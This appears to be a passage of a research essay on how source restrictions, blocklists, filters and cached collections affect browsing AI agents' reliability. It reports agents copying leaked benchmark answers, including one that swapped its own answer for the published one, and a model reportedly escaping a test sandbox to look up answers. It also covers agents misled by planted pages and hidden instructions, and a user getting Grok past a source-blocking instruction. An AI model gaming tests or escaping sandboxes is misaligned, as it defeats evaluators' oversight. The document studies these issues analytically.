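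An agent can also find bad advice when nobody is trying to influence it. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared an agent's answers about risky medical treatments with and without Google Search. In most of the cases they reviewed, searching made the agent more willing to accept the treatment, often because it had found personal blogs.

### How well do agents judge sources unaided?

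*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions that called for a product or service recommendation in health, finance, law or consumer technology. The researchers replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting a chosen target, and counted a success when the agent recommended the target.

| What the planted pages contain | Average over 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
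|---|---|---|
| Hidden order to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim only in the search snippet | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, but false evidence often did, so a model that resists prompt injection may still be easy to mislead. The overall attack success rate ranged from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

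In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack with agreeing pages succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single fake institution's page made little difference. The model seems to have treated separate pages as independent sources, which is sensible when they are but a serious weakness when one person wrote them all.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source can also make a model prefer it to a claim from a more credible one, at least in the 13 older open models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). The study gave the models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Without repetition, they generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Extra training reduced the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original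 preference for credible sources.

Agents that write long reports are also vulnerable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, took 100 research tasks and wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each. No agent reached the false conclusion without these documents. When the researchers added one to the material the agents could retrieve, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion, averaged over six combinations of software and model. Documents that looked like research papers were the most persuasive, and social media posts were the least. Timing mattered even more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents entered at the start and 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report, when there was little research left that could contradict them.

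Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with search access had all judged misleading, so those judgments don't show that models usually catch falsehoods. But three of the five models also ran the research agents, which then accepted many of the same false conclusions. Models show the same inconsistency with prompt injections.

Both experiments guaranteed that false pages would be available to the agent, so they measure how easily agents are fooled, not how often this happens in practice.

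### What happened when chatbots stopped declining to answer

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of responses and gave no real answer in 31%. A year later, they repeated it in 35% and always answered, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard attributes this "structural tradeoff" to live web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

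The same figures imply that correct debunkings rose from 51% to 65%. Whether the change was an improvement therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If a false answer does k times as much harm as a refusal, the harm per hundred questions was 31 + 18k in 2024 and 35k in 2025. The 2025 chatbots were worse if k is above about 1.8. For a user choosing health insurance, k is surely higher, because a refusal wastes a few minutes and a false answer about a deductible could cost thousands of dollars.

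Comparing these two months may exaggerate the change, however. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports only 20% false claims and 5% non-responses, one month before the 35%. NewsGuard picks new claims each time, and a few difficult ones can move the average a lot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had also updated their chatbots to decline fewer questions, so web search wasn't the only change.

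These rates also don't describe ordinary use, because NewsGuard bases its questions on its own catalogue of falsehoods that are already spreading. It asks about each one neutrally, then with a question that assumes the claim is true, and then as someone who wants to produce misinformation. Asking about deductibles is very different from asking why Ukraine's president banned an app that he never banned.

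An assistant's good record on a broad set of questions is weak evidence of how it will handle questions that propagandists have prepared for. In the 2025 study *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Perplexity had the best sources of the assistants tested, with 86% credible and only 0.7% not credible. Yet in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, as The Decoder reports, Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time.

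Newer results are somewhat better. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked the six most-used chatbots in the US 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. The July test left out users who want misinformation, so the two results don't form a trend.

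NPR also found that the chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search engine results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. If a restriction makes an agent less useful and its user goes back to ordinary search, the user may read more falsehoods.

Google objected that such questions are "rare" and unlike normal use, which is a fair criticism of the rates as estimates of everyday risk. But someone planting a false page will choose a rare question if they can, because fewer good pages compete with theirs.

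### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. Several researchers concluded that the articles were meant for machines to read, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

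NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported a test of ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses and linked to the network's articles in 56 responses.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found far less. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. The 34 citations came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's own questions and 20 from questions that closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites. Questions about broad claims that the mainstream press had debunked produced no Pravda citations.

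Their explanation is that the chatbot cites a Pravda site when it is the only one with an answer, because good sources have published little or nothing on the topic (a "data void"). They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for treating some answers that flagged a claim the same as answers that simply repeated it. NewsGuard's scoring rules do count a response as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

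The reply also has weaknesses. Most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked the same question, so the 416 responses are closer to 52 independent results, one for each combination of chatbot and question. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot.

The two explanations also overlap. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void and fills it at the same time, because no honest outlet reports an event that never happened. Lawfare likewise attributes some failures to data voids and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

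Blocking Pravda sites would let good sources through if the sites were crowding them out on well-covered topics. But if Pravda sites mostly appear where there are no good sources, blocking them leaves the agent with little or nothing to use. The agent should then report that it found no reliable information, which is better than repeating a falsehood but brings back the non-responses of 2024. It could instead guess or rely on another unreliable site.

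NewsGuard doubts that a blocklist would work. The network keeps adding domains, and it only republishes other people's claims, so an agent that can't open its sites can still find the same stories at their source.

### Reputable sites turn AI crawlers away more often

Publishers also restrict what agents read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% excluded at least one AI crawler entirely, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

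Many of these rules target crawlers that collect training data, which a browsing agent doesn't need. But about 45% of the reputable sites also excluded ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages at a user's request, while under 5% of the misinformation sites did. If reputable pages on a topic outnumbered unreliable ones by ten to one, the ratio would fall to between five and six to one for an agent that obeys these rules.

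That would hardly matter for a major story. But if only two reputable outlets have covered a story, and each has a 45% chance of excluding the agent, the agent is shut out of both about one time in five. Publishers' rules can therefore create a data void for agents on a topic that human readers can easily look up.

The actual skew is probably smaller than in the robots.txt figures, because compliance is voluntary and some sites block crawlers in other ways. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages using the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse. An agent working inside the user's own browser may not identify itself as a crawler.

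A developer who wants agents to read better sources may therefore get more from paying publishers for access than from blocking bad sites.

### Blocking, ranking or labelling

Blocking sites is the simplest remedy. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose training data excludes the Pravda network, other domains under EU sanctions, and sites on public and custom blacklists. The same lists could stop an agent from opening those sites. Most users would lose little of value, but the lists go out of date as new domains appear.

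Blocking can also hide where a claim came from. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. An agent limited to approved sites might have found the same numbers copied onto one of those sites, with no sign of their origin.

Ranking sources by reliability puts the best pages first without removing any. This helps people a lot because they read search results from the top, but it helps an agent that reads all ten results much less. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the planted documents came first and 64.5% when they came last. Chen, Ren and colleagues also found that position had no significant effect. Ranking would make a difference only if it also removed the lowest results, which is a form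 of blocking, or showed the agent each site's score, which is a form of labeling.

A label lets the agent read a bad source with a warning attached. This preserves the most information, but it works only if the agent heeds the warning. In a similar test, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Belief*) had five models rate the credibility of false notices from one to seven. A user then asked the models to act on each notice, for example by making a payment. When a model had rated a notice three or lower, it still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

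Reminding the models of their own ratings helped some of them. Harmful actions fell from 83% to 56% for Gemma 2 9B and from 29% to 11% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but stayed at 99% for Qwen3 14B. A general warning about false notices cut Gemini's rate to 7%, but the model completed only 48% of legitimate requests, down from 89%. Labels might work better for a leading model that is only comparing plans, because four of the five models tested were small open ones and the users had directly asked for the action.

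Suspicion can also make an agent reject true information. No planted page fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test. But when the researchers asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, it wrongly dismissed the program or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, with no false pages present. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted pages about an invented add-on, the model recommended installing the add-on every time.

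Checking takes more work than labelling, and its results are also mixed. Zhu and colleagues told agents to treat each claim as unverified until better evidence confirmed it, and had a second agent check the finished report. With both measures, the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion fell to 15% for the best model. It was still 62% for the worst model, perhaps because the checker searched the same material and found the planted documents again.

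### Who would rate the sources?

A developer could buy ratings, use a government's list, write its own or let the model decide. NewsGuard has collected data on more than 35,000 sources, which it says it supplies for use as guardrails for AI models (NewsGuard, 2025). It is a natural candidate for a developer buying ratings, but this business also gives it a commercial interest in audits that show chatbots failing. When it published its Pravda audit, it also announced a new service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations. The audit could still be right, but the commercial interest is a good reason to want its full set of questions.

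A government's list has legal authority, but it may reflect foreign policy as well as accuracy. Lists of state-controlled media, such as those NPR used to classify links, show who runs a site, but not whether a particular article is true. A model can judge every page itself, but an attacker can fool it with a fake institute or a page laid out like a research paper. If a developer keeps its list secret, users can't allow for its mistakes.

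Language is another problem. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site, and acknowledge that its ratings involve subjective judgement and focus on English-language sources. Chatbots seem to need more help in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims or failed to answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR of a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. An agent restricted to well-rated English sites could not have read that debunking.

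Any rating of a whole site will also misjudge some of its pages. And people can pass off a false story as the work of a reputable publication. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video imitating the magazine. A high rating for *Le Point* would have made the story look more credible unless the agent checked the magazine's own site.

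Ratings can make the problem of slanted pages worse. In the insurance task, an insurer's website would probably score well because it names its owner and gets its prices right, while an anonymous complaints forum would score badly. But the insurer has a strong incentive to leave out how often it refuses claims, and customers report those refusals on the forum.

The assistant would do better to choose sources separately for each kind of fact. It could take the deductible only from the insurer's policy document, because a mistake there would matter most and the insurer is the best authority. It could look for refusal rates in a regulator's records and use the forum to learn what people complain about. If several comparison sites agree on a figure, it could check whether they got it from the same place before counting them as separate evidence.

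## What does an agent lose when it can read less?

An assistant can pick the best source for each fact only if it can open that source. Lists, filters, cached copies and length caps keep out some legitimate pages along with the hostile ones, so the insurance user may not get a regulator's complaint figures. Developers don't intend these losses, but in other cases they withhold accurate information on purpose, such as the answers to a test or the details of how to make a virus more infectious.

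When a restriction unintentionally blocks a page, it does the most harm if that page is the only one with the answer, and little if the model already knows the answer or can find it elsewhere. Restrictions meant to keep information from an agent often only partly succeed, because the same information tends to be online in several places.

### The web on and off

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how Alibaba's research agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored on six medical tests, with and without web search. Some of the gain from search came from pages that contained both a test question and its answer. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of questions for which the agent opened such a page.

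| Test | Without web search | With web search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, and leaked answers can explain only about one of those points. Leaks were common on MedMCQA, but the agent still scored about 85% on the questions without leaked answers. On MedQA and MMLU, where the model already answered about nine in ten questions correctly without search, search added two or three points.

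Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, also found that search helped Perplexity's agents much more on some tests than on others. Turning search on roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's most thorough agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and more than doubled its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Search made almost no difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

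How much an agent loses without web access depends on the question. An insurance assistant can explain what a deductible is without opening a page, but it would need to look up this year's premiums.

### Searching a fixed collection

A developer could instead let an agent search only documents collected in advance. The best-known test of this approach is *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, and a collection of 100,195 web documents. The collection includes human-checked pages that support each answer and many similar pages that don't.

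Within that collection, scores depended heavily on how the agent searched and how much of each page it could read. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| What GPT-4.1 could read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The first 512 tokens of each result from a keyword search | 14.6% |
| The first 512 tokens of each result from a better search tool | 35.4% |
| The same, plus whole documents on request | 43.6% |
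| All the supporting pages, handed over at once | 93.5% |

The stronger GPT-5 scored 55.9% with the keyword search and 70.1% with the better tool.

The second and third rows give a rough estimate of the effect of a length cap. GPT-4.1 scored about 8 points lower when it read only the openings, even though the answer was in the opening of at least one key document for 86.5% of the questions. The bottom row shows that the model could nearly always answer once it had the right pages, so most of its failures came from not finding them.

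An agent can score higher when it searches a smaller collection. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added about 9.7 million general web pages to the collection, the score of Qwen3-32B, a weak open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the better search tool, but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. A restriction that removes irrelevant pages may therefore improve an agent's answers, though results from weak models are thin evidence for that.

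These scores overstate how well fixed collections work, because the researchers built this one around the questions. They dropped 137 questions because their software couldn't retrieve at least one of the pages cited as evidence, in some cases because the AI model that proposed the page had invented its address. They dropped more when human checkers couldn't find enough support for the answer. A developer who writes an allowlist doesn't know the questions in advance and can't drop the ones the list doesn't cover.

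Newer collections have the same bias. *CORE* (2026) describes one with 232 questions that limits agents to a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. Another has 553 million documents, but its builders kept a question only if the collection supported every step of the answer.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a realistic allowlist. Han and colleagues came closest by limiting Perplexity's agents to searching Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and test data. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the agents did much worse than when they could search all pages published before each test's release. But nobody would choose Hugging Face as the only source for general questions, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would do with a well-chosen list.

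### When the page with the answer is missing

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested a harsher restriction using the BrowseComp-Plus collection. It removed every page that supported the correct answer and left the misleading ones. The agents could search as before and didn't know pages were missing.

| Model | No tools | Search with the supporting pages removed | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% |
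| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% |

The open-web figures come from the original BrowseComp and are averages over four attempts. In the other two columns, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, so the table probably understates the advantage of the open web.

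Every model did worse with the stripped collection than with no tools, and the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The researchers think this happens because agents mostly search to confirm their own guesses. More than half of the search queries they examined contained key information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a page it had read. When an agent with a correct guess finds no support for it, the agent drifts towards a wrong answer that some page seems to support.

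This is a worst case, because ordinary blocking rarely removes every good page while leaving so many misleading ones. The agent may also have declined to guess on some of the questions it lost, which does less harm than answering wrongly. Still, a developer who has to block most of the good sources on a topic might get better answers by turning search off for that topic.

How much a wrongly blocked page matters depends on how many other pages contain the same fact. Suppose a restriction blocks each page with probability b, independently of the others, and each fact appears on m pages. The agent loses a given fact with probability b^m. If the answer needs k such facts, the agent loses at least one with probability

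1 − (1 − b^m)^k.

If b is 5% and six facts each appear on only one page, the agent loses at least one fact about 26% of the time. If each fact appears on three pages, that falls below 0.1%. So a restriction that hardly affects questions about well-known insurers could ruin an answer that depends on one local news report. In practice, blocks aren't independent. A rule that excludes one forum probably excludes most forums, so a complaint that appears on three forums is probably about as likely to be lost as one that appears on a single forum.

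Stale copies cause a similar loss. The main test in *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each needing a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them without tools, but scored between 28.0% and 43.2% with live search. An agent with only copies from before those 90 days would lack a necessary fact for every question, so it would probably do about as badly as an agent with no tools.

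Old pages are much more useful for settled facts. Han and colleagues limited agents to pages published before each test was released, and the agents still did far better on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with no search. They did somewhat worse than with the whole web, although the questions shouldn't have needed newer information. Part of that gap may be because the agents couldn't read later pages that discuss the test questions.

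### What the insurance assistant would lose

Suppose the user also wants to know whether the three insurers pay claims. Customer reviews are on the complaints forum, and a regulator publishes refusal rates and penalties. Each restriction would stop the agent from reading different pages.

| Restriction | The three plans | Reviews | Regulator's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of the three insurers | Kept | Lost | Lost |
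| Highly rated sites only | Kept | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Cached copies only | Kept, perhaps with last year's premiums and without personal quotes | Older threads kept | Older reports kept, recent penalties lost |
| Filter that blocks whole pages | Lost only after a false alarm | Any thread with a detected attack lost, including its honest posts | Lost only after a false alarm |
| Masking of outsiders' text | Kept | Reduced to numbers, dates and short fixed answers | Kept |
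| Length cap | Main benefits kept, exclusions near the end lost | First posts in each thread kept | Summary kept, tables at the end lost |

An assistant with restricted access is most likely to keep the insurers' own pages and most likely to lose the reviews, and that alone can change its recommendation. Suppose plan A's premium is $600 a year lower than plan B's, but the regulator's figures show that A's insurer refuses 20% of claims by value, while B's refuses 8%. A family with $10,000 of claims a year would expect to lose $1,200 more to refusals under plan A, which makes plan B $600 a year cheaper overall. An assistant that can read only the insurers' sites would see the lower premium and recommend plan A.

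Adding the regulator's site to the allowlist would correct this at very little risk. The forum is harder to replace, because only its posts describe things like a refusal letter that arrived three days before an operation. Limits on actions also stop the assistant from completing some tasks, but it can still read all of these pages.

### Withholding test answers

Some restrictions are meant to lower an agent's score. The answers to published tests often end up online, where an agent with web access can look them up. An ordinary user would be glad to have these accurate answers, but looking them up defeats the purpose of the test, which is to find out whether the agent can answer questions that nobody has already answered for it.

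Han and colleagues checked the pages that Perplexity's three agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the published one and submitted the published one. The test's creators had restricted access to the original, but other people had uploaded open copies.

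The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions from the three tests, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point, a difference that matters mainly when companies are competing for first place.

Blocking one site doesn't remove test answers from the rest of the web. Wang and colleagues checked 100 MedQA questions and found that Gemini Deep Research had opened a page containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it gained little from those pages. Valyu, a commercial agent, opened no such pages for the same questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But its leakage rate was 78% on another test, whose questions come from PubMed articles,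 so limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't keep out test answers that those sources contain.

Anthropic dealt with leaks by blocking specific pages and running the questions again. In its corrected system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says an improved check found 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the agents still solved eight of the 11, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that five of 11 answers were still correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

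In these cases the restriction removed a shortcut, and the agents often found the answer legitimately instead. This suggests that counting every leaked answer as wrong is too strict. Anthropic did that for the single-agent results, marking three more Opus answers and nine more Sonnet answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

Leaks are harder to block when a test uses past events. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that agents tested on old software bugs can look up how programmers fixed them. The fix may be in the project's ordinary history, which the agent might also need for honest work. Using a sealed collection of documents avoids this, but then the agent isn't being tested on the live web.

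A tester also has to enforce the restriction outside the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The report of the escape drew scrutiny in August 2026.

### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Developers can restrict a model's access to hazardous information earlier, during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted any document with two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

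The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, scoring at chance in one format, and showed no measurable loss of general ability. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

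But the filtered models could still use the information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract in their context, so a browsing agent built on such a model could recover the missing knowledge by opening the paper.

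They also tried "circuit breaking", extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Models with this training resisted answering even when given the abstract. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

A reading restriction could therefore stop an agent from looking up information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could open databases of sensitive research only to trusted users. A vaccine researcher could still get the information through the agent, but an anonymous user could not. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can connect it to any search tool.

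They also argue that an agent adds little danger if the information is easy to search for, since a person could find it themselves. This is convincing when one search leads to one clear page, but less so when the information is scattered. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 93.5% when it was given the right pages, which suggests that finding them can be much of the work. An agent that does this work saves a malicious user a lot of effort.

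The experiment may also make recovery look too easy, because the researchers gave each model the right abstract, while an agent would have to find it first. If agents mostly search from their own guesses, as *LiveBrowseComp* found, a model that knows nothing about a subject may not know what to look for. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than planning and carrying out laboratory work.

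Moonshot applied a similar filter to hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

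The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable at hacking. It solved 81% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. Maier notes that much of the skill seems to come with general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from general ability because it depends more on particular facts.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't show whether web access would restore the missing 9.5 points. That probably depends on what the model lost. If it lost facts, such as how a Linux kernel protection works, it could look them up, as the filtered biology models did with their abstracts. But the company also removed security exercises from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reading a few pages may not replace that practice.

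The flaws in Moonshot's test were already public, though, so people may have posted working exploits for some of them. A model with web access could copy those exploits, as Perplexity's agents copied test answers from Hugging Face, so the missing training would hardly matter for those flaws.

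## Does restricting sources make an agent less honest?

Suppose a broker offers the insurance assistant to its customers and lets it open only the three insurers' sites. A customer asks whether plan A's insurer pays its claims. The assistant finds nothing about refused claims and recommends plan A. Every figure in its answer may be correct, but the customer can still badly misunderstand the plan.

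The assistant says something false if it writes that the insurer has no record of refusing claims. If it accurately repeats what the insurers publish but leaves out the regulator's and customers' pages because it couldn't open them, it gives a one-sided picture. If it lets the customer believe it searched the whole web, it hides the restriction.

Blocking pages gives the assistant a one-sided picture, but whether it misleads the customer depends on how it reports what it found. An assistant that writes "I could open only the insurers' own sites, so I can't tell how often they refuse claims" has no more information than one that doesn't mention the restriction, but its customer knows where to look next. "I found no complaints" is a harder case because it is true, but most customers would take it to mean that the assistant had looked for some.

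If the search tool removes blocked sites before returning results, the model may have no information about the restriction. It can then honestly report that it found no complaints, and the broker, who wrote the list, is responsible for the false impression.

### The Grok instruction

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on X found a new line in the chatbot's standing instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025) reports that the line was in the instructions for Grok's search function.

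Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He blamed an employee who had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He thought the episode showed the system working, because xAI lets users read its instructions.

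He has a point, since users caught the line quickly. But on this account, one employee could change what a popular chatbot read about the company's owner, and no colleague had to approve it. Users found the line only because it was in the written instructions. If someone had instead removed the same pages from the search index, users could not have discovered the removal by reading the instructions.

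The line excluded sources by their conclusion, so it ruled out both careful studies and rumours if they criticised Musk, but allowed articles defending him. It didn't require Grok to say anything false. VentureBeat reports that the user who posted the screenshots briefly got Grok past the instruction, and the chatbot bluntly criticised both Musk and Trump.

*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by July 2025 xAI had given Grok a broader rule, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The rule tells the model to discount a whole class of sources, including accurate reports, though it doesn't block any of them. Such rules can be fair. An insurance broker's assistant, for example, should probably assume that insurers' marketing is biased. But the customer would want to know about the rule, especially if it applied only to the broker's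 competitors.

### Refusals, deflections and missing sentences

Researchers have measured the censorship of topics much more than hidden rules about sources, and much of that work concerns Chinese models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from several countries with questions about political figures. Those from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere. The study separates error messages and canned replies, which at least show the user that something stopped the answer, from refusals that the model writes itself. Those written refusals are harder to interpret because they include some answers stating that the model had no information about the politician, which may have been true.

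A model can omit information without refusing to answer, so counting refusals misses some omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with its final answers. The model rarely refused outright, but its answers sometimes left out sensitive material that appeared in its reasoning. A gap alone is weak evidence of suppression, since any answer leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. Stronger evidence is that the gaps were most prominent when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act together.

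In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. When asked to label how likely the same texts were to mobilise people, three of four Chinese models did so without refusing. These three labelled political criticism with little power to mobilise as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so the evasive answers probably don't come from a failure to understand the texts.

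*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports the case closest to a browsing agent, because the trigger was in the documents the models received. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. References to the Hong Kong protests led to refusals even for companies outside China. Eight models from Chinese providers refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%, and no other model refused anything. The low average doesn't help an investor researching Kweichow Moutai, but the investor can at least see the refusal and try another model. An agent that silently skipped the report and answered from weaker sources would do more harm.

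When a model refuses a prompt, it can be hard to tell political censorship from ordinary caution. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the politics from the prompt and checking whether the model refuses less often. Testers could look for hidden source rules in a similar way, by asking the same question about several public figures and comparing the sources the agent cites. The Grok instruction named two people, so such a test might have exposed it even if xAI had kept its instructions secret.

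### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

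OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives web pages and other tool results no authority by default, so a model should not obey an order in a forum post. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an exception from October 2025, which lets a model sometimes give a tool result implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and has no unintended side effects. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program presumably wants it to follow the instructions on the installation page.

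Under this order, the broker's restriction overrides the customer's request for a wider search. In the 2025 version, OpenAI defends giving developers wide latitude by saying it trusts that developers with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That may work for restrictions that customers notice, but customers can't leave a broker because of a restriction they don't know about.

OpenAI promises openness about the important rules in its own consumer products, including significant changes it makes through system messages or because of local law. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it, so a broker could keep its list secret without breaking these commitments. Mowshowitz reports that the commitments are unchanged in the new version.

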